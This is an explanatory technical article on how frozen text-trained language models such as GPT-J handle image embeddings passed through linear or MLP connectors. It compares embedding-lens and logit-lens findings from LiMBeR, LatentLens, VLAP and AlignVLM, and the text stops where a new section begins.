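# How frozen language models process linearly projected image embeddings

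## How can a language model trained only on text take an image as input?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, a list of a few thousand numbers called a word embedding, and it first replaces every token in a text with its vector. The rest of the network processes these vectors the same way regardless of where they came from, so the model can also take an image as input if something first converts the image into vectors of the right length. Many vision-language models, which caption images and answer questions about them, work this way.

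In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) froze a text-trained language model, meaning that they kept its weights fixed, and trained an image encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, to supply its input. The encoder could therefore learn to produce whatever vectors the language model responded to. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) also froze the image encoder, which was already trained, so it could not adapt to the language model. They trained only a single matrix between the two networks and called this set-up LiMBeR, for Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces. The language model could still describe the images, though not always well.

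A matrix multiplication is close to the simplest possible connection between two networks, which makes the result hard to explain. The matrix may turn image content into something like words, the language model may do this with weights trained only on text, or both may contribute.

### One image through LiMBeR

The LiMBeR model that most cleanly separates vision from text joins BEIT, an image encoder, to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. BEIT learned by filling in masked parts of images, without captions or labels, so neither model had trained on the other's kind of data. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) chose to study this pairing for that reason in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They compare it to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, about whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise by eye the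 objects they knew by touch. The comparison is slightly inexact because the matrix connecting the two models was trained on captioned images.

*Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes the steps. LiMBeR first resizes the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. BEIT divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square, and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 196 patches. BEIT uses attention between patches, so the vector for a patch of mane can already contain information about the rest of the horse.

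LiMBeR then multiplies each BEIT vector by the same matrix to get a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of a GPT-J word embedding. The matrix is the only part LiMBeR trains, and it has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 entries, about 0.07% of the number of weights in GPT-J.

The 196 projected vectors, called visual tokens, are followed by the word embeddings of the three tokens in "A picture of", so GPT-J's input is a table of 199 rows and 4,096 columns. GPT-J returns a probability for every possible next token. Schwettmann and colleagues append the most likely one to the input and run the model again to extend the caption.

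Merullo and colleagues call the visual tokens soft prompts. In an ordinary prompt, every vector is the embedding of a token from a fixed list. Each vector in a soft prompt can be any point in the 4,096-dimensional space, including points far from every word, and is learned through training rather than typed by a person. The term doesn't specify what the vectors mean, and whether they lie near word embeddings has to be measured.

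### Inside the language model

GPT-J is a transformer with 28 layers, and it keeps one running vector for each of the 199 positions. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer changes it by addition only:

`h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l`

The vector h_0 is a word embedding at a text position and a projected BEIT vector at an image position. The final vector is h_0 plus 56 additions, two per layer. Much of the analysis of these models depends on this sum, because it lets a researcher estimate how much a single addition contributed to a given word.

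Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At position i it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position j up to and including i. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and then adds up a further set of vectors, the values, in those proportions:

`attention at i = Σ_(j≤i) w_ij · V h_j`

Here V is a fixed matrix and w_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. Each layer of GPT-J runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel and sums their results.

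The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Inside GPT-J, the top left patch therefore receives nothing from the rest of the image, although BEIT may already have mixed some of it in, while the bottom right patch can draw on all 195 others. Because the image comes before the text, the words can draw on every patch, but no patch can draw on the words. The vectors at the image positions are therefore the same at every layer whether the text that follows is "A picture of" or a question about the colour of a bus.

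The MLP, a small two-step network, works on each position separately. Schwettmann and colleagues write GPT-J's version as

`MLP(h) = W_out · GELU(W_in · h)`

W_in expands the 4,096 numbers to 16,384, one for each unit, or neuron. The GELU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. W_out holds one fixed vector per unit and adds these up, each scaled by its unit's activity. So when the incoming vector matches a unit's row of W_in, the unit adds its fixed vector to the stream. GPT-J has 28 × 16,384 = 458,752 such units. GPT-J learned their weights from text alone, yet some of them respond to particular image content and promote related words. Researchers call these multimodal neurons.

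The layout varies somewhat between models. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP blocks both take h_(l−1) as input. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) describes another layout, in which attention first adds its output to h_(l−1) and the MLP then takes the sum as input. Its formula also includes the layer norms, which rescale each block's input vector so that the block responds far more to the vector's direction than to its length.

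After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities:

`y = softmax(W_d · h_28)`

GPT-J needs this result only at the last position to write the next word. One can also compute it at the image positions and at earlier layers, but GPT-J doesn't use those scores to write the caption.

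### The caption loss

Merullo and colleagues trained the matrix on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million images with captions. Training ran for 15,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, which comes to some 30.7 million examples, or a little over nine passes through the data. For one image with visual tokens i_1 to i_k and a caption with tokens t_1 to t_m, the quantity to minimise is

`loss = −Σ_n log p(t_n | i_1 … i_k, t_1 … t_(n−1))`

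where n runs over the caption tokens only. The loss falls when GPT-J gives the true next caption token a higher probability.

A language model can take part in training while its own weights stay frozen. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2023) explains that in FROMAGe, a similar model, gradients pass backwards through the frozen language model but update only the linear maps and the embedding of one added token. In LiMBeR, likewise, gradients pass back through all 28 layers of GPT-J before they reach the matrix. Training adjusts the matrix to produce inputs that make GPT-J write the caption, without using a dictionary that pairs patches with words.

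Nothing in the formula compares a visual token with a word embedding. A vector that resembles no word lowers the loss just as well as the embedding of "horse" would, as long as GPT-J then predicts "horse". The formula also ignores GPT-J's predictions at nearly all the image positions. During training, the output at the last visual token predicts the first caption token, and the outputs at the other 195 have no target. In layer 28, those 195 outputs don't affect the loss, because no later attention block uses them. Any sensible word that a researcher decodes from one of them is a by-product that training never directly required.

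### What the set-up rules out

The matrix projects one patch at a time, so only BEIT or GPT-J can combine an ear in one patch with a tail in another. The projection is also linear, which means that the projection of a sum of two vectors is the sum of their projections, and doubling a vector doubles its projection. A linear layer may also add a constant offset, but this only shifts every output by the same amount. The matrix can rotate, stretch or discard directions in BEIT's space, but it cannot apply one rule to animals and another to buildings, whereas a connector with a non-linear step can. However the matrix is trained, the visual tokens vary along at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions available.

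The matrix could still translate images into language before they reach GPT-J. If BEIT already has a direction along which patches of horses differ from other patches, the matrix could map that direction to the embedding of "horse", and the visual tokens would arrive more or less translated. But because the matrix is linear, it can't do any recognising of its own. If GPT-J outputs "horse" for images of horses, either BEIT had already separated horses from other things or GPT-J's layers did.

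Freezing the language model's weights rules out the possibility that it learned to process images. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) follows the LiMBeR design for this reason. Any language features the visual tokens use must have existed before the projection matrix did. Analysis tools built for the text-only model also still work on it.

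CIDEr-D scores a generated caption by comparing it with captions that people wrote for the same image, giving more credit for matching informative words than common ones. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, Merullo and colleagues report a score of 22.3 for BEIT. When BEIT has random weights and a matrix is trained for it in the same way, the score is 5.2, which is probably close to what GPT-J would get by imitating the general style of captions with almost no information from the image. The 17-point difference comes from image content that passed through the single matrix and that GPT-J expressed in words.

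CLIP, an encoder trained to match images to their captions, scores 54.9. Its captions are much better, but they are weaker evidence on the question because language had already shaped CLIP's vectors before LiMBeR used them. Its matrix is also larger, at 3,072 × 4,096, or 12.6 million weights. BEIT's captions are often vague or name something merely related to what the picture shows. Schwettmann and colleagues describe them as on par with CLIP's, which is hard to reconcile with BEIT's score of 22.3 and CLIP's 54.9. Their evidence about neurons therefore comes from a model that often describes images incorrectly.

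### Three kinds of model

Few studies use exactly this set-up, so we have to sort the evidence by how far each model departs from it. The two features that matter most are whether the connector (the trained part between the encoder and the language model) is linear and whether the language model's weights were changed. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained the largest group of models with frozen language models, nine in all, to test a new way of labelling visual tokens.

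| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMBeR, Merullo and colleagues | BEIT, CLIP or NF-ResNet-50 | linear | GPT-J 6B, frozen |
| Venhoff and colleagues | CLIP | linear | Gemma-2-2b-it, frozen |
| FROMAGe, Koh and colleagues | CLIP | linear | OPT-6.7B, frozen |
| Nine models, Krojer and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2 | three-layer MLP | OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B or LLaMA3-8B, frozen |
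| LLaVA-1.5-2 and -3, Shukor and Cord | CLIP | MLP | Vicuna-7B, frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5-4, Shukor and Cord | CLIP | small transformer | Vicuna-7B, frozen |
| Single-task image models, Shukor and Cord | ViT, CLIP or MAE | small transformer | OPT-6.7B, Llama 2-7B or Vicuna-7B, frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL | CLIP; its own encoder | MLP | Vicuna; Qwen2, both fine-tuned |

Results from frozen language models that receive images through a linear map bear directly on the question, but the models differ. Venhoff and colleagues use CLIP, so their 256 visual tokens per image start out closer to language than BEIT's. They also trained their map on more than captions, using first 595,000 captioned images and then 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. FROMAGe compresses a whole image into one visual token and adds an image-retrieval objective to the caption loss. Its results can show that a linear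 map is enough for captioning, but it has no separate patches to examine.

The nine models of Krojer and colleagues pass image embeddings through an MLP to a language model that is frozen, as GPT-J is in LiMBeR. They can therefore be used to study how text-trained weights process visual tokens. But they are not enough by themselves to establish that a linear map would have produced the same tokens, because an MLP can transform different inputs in different ways and might do part of the translation before the language model starts.

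Krojer and colleagues tested how much this matters on one pair, OLMo with CLIP. For each visual token, they retrieved the five closest matches from a large store of vectors that the language model had computed for words in captions, then asked GPT-5 whether any of the matched words fitted the image. At least one word fitted for 72.3% of tokens with the MLP, and the share was 0.2 points lower with a linear connector. On average, 2.1 of a token's five matches stayed the same when the connector changed, compared with 2.5 when only the random seed changed. By this measure, the MLP adds very little over a linear connector. But this is one measure on one pair, and CLIP had trained on captions. A linear connector for DINOv2, which learned without text, would be a harder test and closer to BEIT's case.

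LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL use language models that were fine-tuned on image data. A mechanism found in either one may result from that training, so it can suggest where to look in a frozen model but cannot show that the frozen model has the same mechanism. Krojer and colleagues also tried the OLMo and CLIP pair with the language model unfrozen. They thought the share of interpretable visual tokens might fall, if the weights specialised in vision and drifted from language, or rise, if the weights acted as a more flexible connector. It rose by 5.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning may therefore make visual tokens look more word-like than they are in a frozen model.

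Shukor and Cord also study frozen language models, with much the same motivation, but none of the models they describe has a linear connector. Their single-task models place a five-block transformer between the frozen image encoder and the frozen language model. Ten learned query vectors gather information from the encoder's output, so the language model receives ten vectors, each of which may draw on the whole image. These models have about 7 million trained weights, compared with LiMBeR's 4.2 million, but the more important difference is the connector's attention, which mixes patches and weighs them by content, as a linear map cannot.

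Shukor and Cord's LLaVA-1.5 variants also differ in their connectors. Variants 2 and 3 keep Vicuna frozen behind an MLP, with and without a pretraining stage, and so belong with the nine models of Krojer and colleagues. Variant 4, which most of their multitask analysis relies on, has the transformer connector. Shukor and Cord's general findings about frozen weights are still relevant to LiMBeR, but their findings about individual visual tokens in variant 4 and the single-task models carry over poorly, because a token in those models no longer stands for a patch.

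They also compare the original, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with variant 2. Image and text vectors are more alike in the fine-tuned model, which is consistent with the rise Krojer and colleagues saw when they unfroze OLMo. In most other respects, the tokens behave similarly in both models. This gives some reason to use fine-tuned models as a guide to frozen ones, at least for broad patterns such as how much a visual token changes from layer to layer.

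## Do projected images resemble word embeddings?

If LiMBeR's matrix translates images into words, its visual tokens should lie close to the embeddings of words that fit the image. This is easy to check with the model's weights, using a method called the embedding lens, which finds the few word embeddings in the vocabulary nearest to a visual token. Two groups have applied it to frozen language models on a reasonable scale, and their results differ a lot.

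### The 2023 test on LiMBeR

Schwettmann and colleagues ran 1,000 random COCO images through LiMBeR with BEIT and GPT-J, and replaced each visual token with its five nearest vocabulary tokens. Their supplement defines "nearest" by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

`cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)`

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The baseline applied the same search for nearby words to random vectors of 4,096 numbers. Random vectors contain no information about the images, so if the matrix translates image embeddings into word embeddings, the words found near visual tokens should fit the images better than the words found near random vectors.

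Two automatic scores measured the fit. CLIPScore encodes the image and the text with CLIP's image and text encoders, and rises with the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. BERTScore compares the decoded tokens with captions that people wrote for the image. It uses a language model to compute a vector for each token in context, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the similarities in both directions into one number.

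| Text compared with the image or its captions | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | .3286 |
| Tokens nearest to visual tokens | 19.17 | .3291 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | .5251 |
| Nouns from the human captions | 27.89 | .4470 |

Unrelated text also gets a CLIPScore of 19, so the visual tokens' score of 19 isn't evidence of a partial match. The visual tokens score slightly below random tokens on CLIPScore and slightly above them on BERTScore, and both differences are under 1% of the gap between random tokens and correct nouns. BERTScore is probably the less informative metric here because it favours text that reads like a caption. GPT-J's captions are often wrong, yet they score higher on it than the correct nouns.

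Two groups can have similar averages but different distributions, for instance if a few visual tokens matched very well and the rest badly. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the CLIPScores. Its statistic D is the largest gap, at any score, between the fractions of the two groups that fall below that score. Between real and random, D was .037, a gap of at most 3.7 percentage points, and one at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time (p > .5). Between visual tokens and correct nouns, D was above .9. Taking only the best-scoring patch of each image didn't separate real from random on BERTScore either.

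The supplement lists the decoded tokens for 35 patches of a photograph of a snowboarder. One patch gives "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged", and another gives "vanilla", "Poc", "Heritage", "Tarant" and "bridge". None of the 175 tokens is "snow", "white" or "mountain". But some tokens recur across patches. "+++" appears for six patches and "GY" for four, whereas no token appears for more than one random vector. So the visual tokens seem to share a direction, which is consistent with the narrow cones that Shukor and Cord describe in their models, but the words nearest to that direction don't describe a snowy slope.

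Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation into language happens deeper inside GPT-J. Their test is good evidence that BEIT's visual tokens don't reach GPT-J as recognisable words, but weaker evidence that they are completely unrelated to the right words, because it includes only the top five of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens. If "snow" ranked 40th for a patch of snow, that would be far better than chance, but the test would miss it.

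### Nine more models and a different kind of scoring

Krojer and colleagues assumed for some time that the embedding lens would find little in visual tokens, partly because earlier papers had suggested so. They later wrote that they should have tested this on the first day. When they tested OLMo with CLIP, they found many fitting words, and then built a larger experiment around the comparison.

They paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images paired with text. They trained only the MLP connectors, for 12,000 steps of eight images each, or 96,000 examples. The captions averaged 167 words.

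To score the results, they drew 100 patches from 100 validation images and gave GPT-5 the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five nearest words. GPT-5 could accept a word as concrete (it names something visible in the box), abstract (it describes a related idea, such as an activity or mood), or global (it names something elsewhere in the image). A patch's visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five words.

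This is a lenient standard, so it matters whether people would apply it in the same way. Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves, 360 of them from the embedding lens, and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

The reported κ of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51%. GPT-5's agreement was therefore roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is adequate for comparing models, but less so for trusting the exact percentage for any one model.

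| Language model | Visual tokens with at least one fitting word among the five nearest embeddings |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% |
| Qwen2-7B | under 20% |

Each range covers three encoders and all the layers tested, including the input, so the value at the input lies somewhere within it. With 100 patches per measurement, the sampling error is up to about ten percentage points either way. That is too small to explain the difference between OLMo and Qwen2, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

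The percentages also include some accidental matches. When Krojer and colleagues applied their own method, which uses words taken from captions, to a connector trained for only 100 steps, GPT-5 still accepted about 12% of visual tokens, a rate they call near random. The rate of accidental matches may be different for the embedding lens, but compared with 12%, Qwen2's result of under 20% looks small.

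A few randomly drawn examples at the input illustrate the figures. For one patch in OLMo with SigLIP, the three nearest words are "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", which at least sound like descriptions. For another patch in the same model, the list includes "218" and "Education".

### Why do the two results differ?

Both groups used cosine similarity, so the choice of distance can't be the reason, although different distances can give very different neighbours.

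BEIT's lack of language training is another possible explanation, but an encoder can supply visual tokens whose nearest words fit the image without such training. All the OLMo models reach at least 34%, including the one with DINOv2, which never learned from text either. The DINOv2 result doesn't rule out this explanation for BEIT, because the two encoders learned in different ways. But BEIT may simply separate objects less well, as its poor captions in LiMBeR suggest.

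The language model seems to matter more. Krojer and colleagues used the same encoders, connector type and captions throughout, and changing only the language model raised the share from under 20% to 34% or more. A single language model is therefore a poor basis for a general claim in either direction. The near-chance result from 2023 is roughly what one would expect if GPT-J behaves like Qwen2, but something else must account for the difference if it behaves like OLMo. GPT-J isn't among the nine, so this comparison doesn't show which one it resembles.

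The scoring must also contribute. Suppose a patch shows blue sky above a harbour, and its five nearest tokens are "blue", "GY", "ear", "done" and "Sets". GPT-5 would probably count the visual token as interpretable because "blue" matches. CLIPScore would compare all five tokens, four of them noise, with a picture that is mostly harbour, so the score might be no higher than for random text. The 2023 comparison also accounts for chance by using random vectors, while the GPT-5 percentages include chance matches.

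Still, lenient scoring probably wouldn't make the 2023 result resemble OLMo's. In the list for the snowboarder image, GPT-5 might accept "attire" or "stripe" for the rider's clothes, but very few of the other tokens plausibly relate to the photograph. One image isn't enough to estimate a percentage.

That leaves the connector and the training captions. LiMBeR has a linear map trained on short web captions, whereas the nine models have an MLP trained on captions several sentences long. Long captions mention more parts of an image, which may push more patches towards content that has a name. Krojer and colleagues tried a linear connector and one-sentence captions, and neither changed much, but they scored both with caption words in context, so the effect on the embedding lens is unknown. The most useful missing experiment would be having GPT-5 judge LiMBeR's visual tokens and random vectors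 side by side.

In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) also used cosine similarity to find the nearest word embeddings, in a LLaVA-type model with an MLP connector. They did this after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of the first training stage, which trains only the connector, and again after fine-tuning the whole model. For a photograph of apples, the neighbours changed from "numerous" and "Arts" to "five" and "Green Apple". The word "five" is interesting because no single patch contains five apples. But they show only two images and don't say how many patches have fitting neighbours. They also count "Wed Kiss" as a meaningful match for a picture of a poem, which shows how easy it is to find meaning in a short list of words.

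### Direction and length

Even when the nearest word fits, its embedding isn't very close to the visual token. In their first look at OLMo with CLIP, Krojer and colleagues found cosine similarities of roughly 0.07 to 0.15 between visual tokens at the input and their closest word embeddings. The vectors are therefore almost at right angles, between 81 and 86 degrees apart. At a similarity of 0.15, only about 2% of the visual token's squared length lies along the direction of the word embedding.

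Small cosine similarities mean more in high-dimensional spaces than in low-dimensional ones. The similarity between two random vectors of 4,096 numbers is typically within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero. If 50,000 word embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, a random vector's similarity to the closest one would be about 0.07. The lower end of the observed range is therefore what chance would produce, and the upper end is twice that. This comparison is only a rough guide because real embeddings don't point in unrelated directions, but it suggests that a visual token can contain a detectable trace of a fitting word while most of the vector is something else.

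Visual tokens also often have norms (vector lengths) 10 to 100 times those of text tokens across the layers of the nine models. The largest visual token norms in OLMo are about 1,000, while some in Llama 3 and Qwen2 exceed 100,000. Visual tokens from DINOv2 have the largest norms in every language model.

A vector can be this long because a few of its values are huge or because all of them are fairly large. A few huge values would dominate the cosine similarities used by the embedding lens. Krojer and colleagues plotted all the values of the longest visual token from each model and found a bell-shaped distribution every time, so the extra length is spread over all 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation was 10 to 20 for OLMo and about 1,700 to 11,000 for the other two. These standard deviations are consistent with the lengths, because a vector of 4,096 values centred on zero is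 about 64 times as long as their standard deviation.

This check used only one extreme visual token per model. The token came from the input for Llama 3 but from layer 24 for OLMo and Qwen2, so the check is direct evidence about the input only for Llama 3.

The choice of distance matters so much because of the lengths. Take a visual token v = (30, 40), which has length 50, and two words, a = (2, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Word b points in the same direction as v, while a is 53 degrees away.

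| | Word a = (2, 0) | Word b = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with v | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean distance from v | √(28² + 40²) = 48.8 | √(29.4² + 39.2²) = 49.0 |
| Dot product with v | 60 | 50 |

Euclidean distance picks a, the word in the wrong direction, because a is longer. This happens whenever the visual token is far longer than the words. The squared distance is

`|v − w|² = |v|² + |w|² − 2 |v| |w| cos θ`

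and the first term is the same for every word. When |v| is very large, the last term decides the order, and it depends on |w| cos θ, the word's length multiplied by its cosine similarity. For a this is 1.2 and for b it is 1. A long word can therefore beat a better-aligned one, and the same is true of the dot product. Cosine similarity avoids the problem.

It is also closer to what the language model computes, because of the layer norms. But length still matters in the residual stream. If a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a text token of the same length, the token turns by 45 degrees. The same addition turns a visual token of length 1,000 by about 0.6 degrees. A very long visual token should therefore keep its direction through more layers, unless the blocks add correspondingly larger vectors to it.

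Word embeddings may not be the best comparison for visual tokens. Krojer and colleagues find closer matches among vectors for words in context, and Venhoff and colleagues find that the language model's middle-to-late layers align better with the image encoder's outputs than early layers do.

### Does it help to train visual tokens towards words?

Results from the nine models don't suggest that a visual token has to be near a word embedding to be useful. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each model's captions on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen2 with CLIP scored highest, at 7.08, and OLMo with DINOv2 scored lowest, at 4.30. Yet the embedding lens finds fitting words for fewer than 20% of the visual tokens in the Qwen2 model, compared with at least 34% in the OLMo model. The encoder has a large effect on caption quality, and closeness to word embeddings doesn't make up for a weak encoder.

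Training projected images to be close to word embeddings might still help. Park, Lee and Sohn (2024) tried this in *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction*, using a set-up very close to LiMBeR, with both models frozen and a single linear layer between them. Their method, VLAP, keeps the caption loss and adds a second loss that ties images and captions to the same words.

The second loss starts by averaging all the visual tokens of an image into one vector, z, and averaging the language model's vectors for the caption into another. Each average then gives a probability for every word k in the vocabulary, based on its dot product with that word's embedding w_k:

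`P_k = exp(z · w_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z · w_j / τ)`

where τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. There is no list of correct words for an image, so VLAP has to create targets. It does this with optimal transport, a method for distributing a fixed amount of weight as favourably as possible. Every image in a batch has the same total weight to distribute over the vocabulary, and each word must receive weight in proportion to its frequency in the training captions. This stops all the images from ending up on the same few words. VLAP computes targets for the captions in the same way. Training then makes the image's probabilities match the caption's target and the caption's probabilities match the image's target.

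Park and colleagues varied the balance between the two losses, using CLIP and OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. CIDEr-D on COCO changed as follows:

| Weight on word assignment | Weight on captions | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 62.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 68.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 64.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 49.6 |

The gain of 18.2 points is large, but the last row may be more informative. In that row, the linear layer was never trained on OPT's caption predictions. It learned only to move the average of an image's visual tokens towards the right words, yet OPT then described images almost as well as after ordinary caption training. A frozen language model can evidently use input that is word-like on average. Caption training alone works about as well, so this is not the only way to produce usable input.

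VLAP also scores 50.7 with BEIT and OPT-1.3B, compared with 22.3 for LiMBeR with BEIT and GPT-J. The language models and training settings differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the new loss. The comparison with CLIP and GPT-J is fairer because both methods use the same frozen models. In that comparison, VLAP scores 75.3 and LiMBeR scores 54.9.

Extra training on matching images with captions can produce more than half of the gain, without using word embeddings as targets. Two common losses that compare images directly with captions raised the score from 51.7 to 61.8. Word embeddings do still seem to be good targets, though there were also many more of them than of the learned vectors they were compared with. When Park and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with 3,000 learned vectors, the score was 38.9, compared with 57.1 for word embeddings under the same rule for sharing out weight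 and the same smoothing. Matching the words' real frequencies raised the word-embedding score to 69.9.

The loss applies only to the average of an image's visual tokens, so it also doesn't make each token resemble a word. If an image has two visual tokens, (10, 1) and (−10, 1), their average is (0, 1), which exactly matches a word at (0, 1), but each token has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with that word. The embedding lens could therefore fail on every patch of a VLAP image even if the assignment were perfect.

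Caption training brings images and text somewhat closer, even though the caption loss doesn't directly reward this. Park and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the averaged visual tokens and the averaged text vectors, using CLIP with a different language model, T5. The distance was 1.378 before training, 0.972 after training with the caption loss alone, and 0.725 with word assignment added. But the centres can be close even if no image is close to its own caption.

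They also argue from arithmetic with images that VLAP's visual tokens inherit the organisation of the language model's vocabulary. When the vector for the Leaning Tower of Pisa is subtracted from the vector for Italy and the vector for the Eiffel Tower is added, the language model writes "A photo of France". Word embeddings are well known for relations of this kind. But the connector is linear, so it preserves the sums and differences of CLIP's vectors. The relation between buildings and countries could already be present in those vectors, so the example doesn't show that the projection made them more like word embeddings.

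### Connectors that can only output mixtures of words

A stricter approach is to build the connector so that it can't produce anything except combinations of word embeddings. In the connector of Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, two linear layers and a softmax turn each vector from the image encoder into a probability p_k for every token in the vocabulary. The visual token is then the weighted average

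`visual token = Σ_k p_k w_k`

The weights are positive and sum to one, so every visual token is a weighted average of word embeddings and lies inside their convex hull, the region they enclose. A visual token therefore can't be longer than the longest word embedding, let alone 100 times as long.

With Llama 3.2 3B, this connector averaged 58.81 over nine tests of reading documents, charts and tables, compared with 53.06 for an MLP. When Masry and colleagues added random noise to the image encoder's outputs, the average fell by 25.54 points with the MLP and by only 1.67 with their connector. They trained the language model along with the connector, so neither result comes from a frozen model. The difference may partly reflect which connector's outputs Llama could adapt to more easily during training.

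Averaging might also help regardless of whether the averaged vectors are word embeddings. A third connector in the comparison, Ovis, takes weighted averages over a table of newly learned vectors and scored 54.72. That is 1.7 points above the MLP, and averaging word embeddings instead of learned vectors added another 4.1. This suggests that the word embeddings matter more than the averaging, although Ovis has to learn its table from scratch and may need more training. The result of the noise test, which didn't include Ovis, may have little to do with language, since a softmax average limits how far noise can push a visual token, whatever vectors it averages.

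A mixture of word embeddings need not resemble any of them. If 100 word embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. Masry and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over all patches of 100 document images, and the highest average for any token was 0.0118. The average would be just as flat if each patch had all its probability on one token and that token differed between patches, so it doesn't support their conclusion that a patch contains too much information for a few discrete tokens.

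The tokens with the highest probabilities were mostly punctuation marks, and the corresponding patches were mostly blank paper. Masry and colleagues suggest that the model reuses punctuation for white space, perhaps because both separate pieces of content. If so, decoding those patches as commas and full stops would reveal little about the page. Restricting the input to words may also cause errors. In one of their examples, the model reads the name "Gorden" as "Garden", possibly, they suggest, because of a pull towards common tokens.

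Liao and colleagues built a similar connector, LangBridge, which combines the embeddings of 19,200 frequent tokens. On general questions about images, it had hardly any advantage over an MLP. With Llama 3 8B, LangBridge scored 64.00 and the MLP 63.24 on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, while on science questions they scored 77.98 and 78.61. With Qwen2.5-7B, LangBridge was ahead on some tests and behind on others. These results make it less likely that word-like input helps in general. It may help with documents because their images contain written words, which a connector that outputs word embeddings has an obvious way to represent. But the two studies also differ in their training data, image encoders and language models, which could explain the different results.

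LangBridge also provides some evidence on whether the words in the mixture carry meaning. It outputs weights over tokens, so one can train it with one language model and then apply those weights to another model's embeddings. Liao and colleagues trained it with Qwen2-0.5B and moved it to Llama 3 8B, where it did about as well as an MLP trained for Llama from the start, with 64.14 on GQA. If the weights were an arbitrary code that worked only with Qwen's embeddings, one would expect the move to hurt performance more. However, Llama was fine-tuned on image data after the move, which could have repaired a poor match. Keeping Llama frozen after the swap would be a much better test.

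## What does the logit lens read from visual tokens at each layer?

A visual token's vector changes as it passes through the language model, so it may resemble no word at the input but resemble one at a later layer. The usual way to check is the logit lens, which takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix, the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score possible output words. The result shows which words the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. The embedding lens instead compares the vector with the model's input vectors for words.

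### The calculation

Wei (2025), in *Investigating Multimodal Interaction in Vision Large Language Models*, includes the final normalisation, which many descriptions of the lens leave out. For a visual token h_l at layer l, the scores are

`logits = W_d · LayerNorm(h_l)`

where W_d is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the layer norm that the language model applies to its own final vector. A researcher can then take the highest-scoring token, list the top five, or apply the softmax function to get a probability for a particular word.

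Suppose that h = (2, 1) and that the vocabulary has only two words, "cat" with the row (1, 0.5) and "the" with the row (3, 0). Leaving out the normalisation for now, the scores are

`cat: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5`

`the: 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6`

The lens returns "the", although "cat" points in exactly the same direction as h and "the" is 27 degrees away. "The" scores higher because its row is 2.7 times as long. Cosine similarity would have ranked "cat" first. The lens is still correct about the output, since a model whose final vector was h would write "the". But a vector can contain a lot of information about cats without "cat" ranking first.

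Normalisation mainly affects the probabilities. Without it, the softmax gives "the" 97%, and if h were ten times as long, "the" would get practically 100%. A common form of layer norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its values. This turns both versions of h into (1.26, 0.63), so "the" gets 90% either way. Normalisation matters for visual tokens because their vectors are often much longer than those of text tokens. In most models, the layer norm also multiplies each dimension by a learned number, which can change how the words rank.

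### Why should image positions produce words at all?

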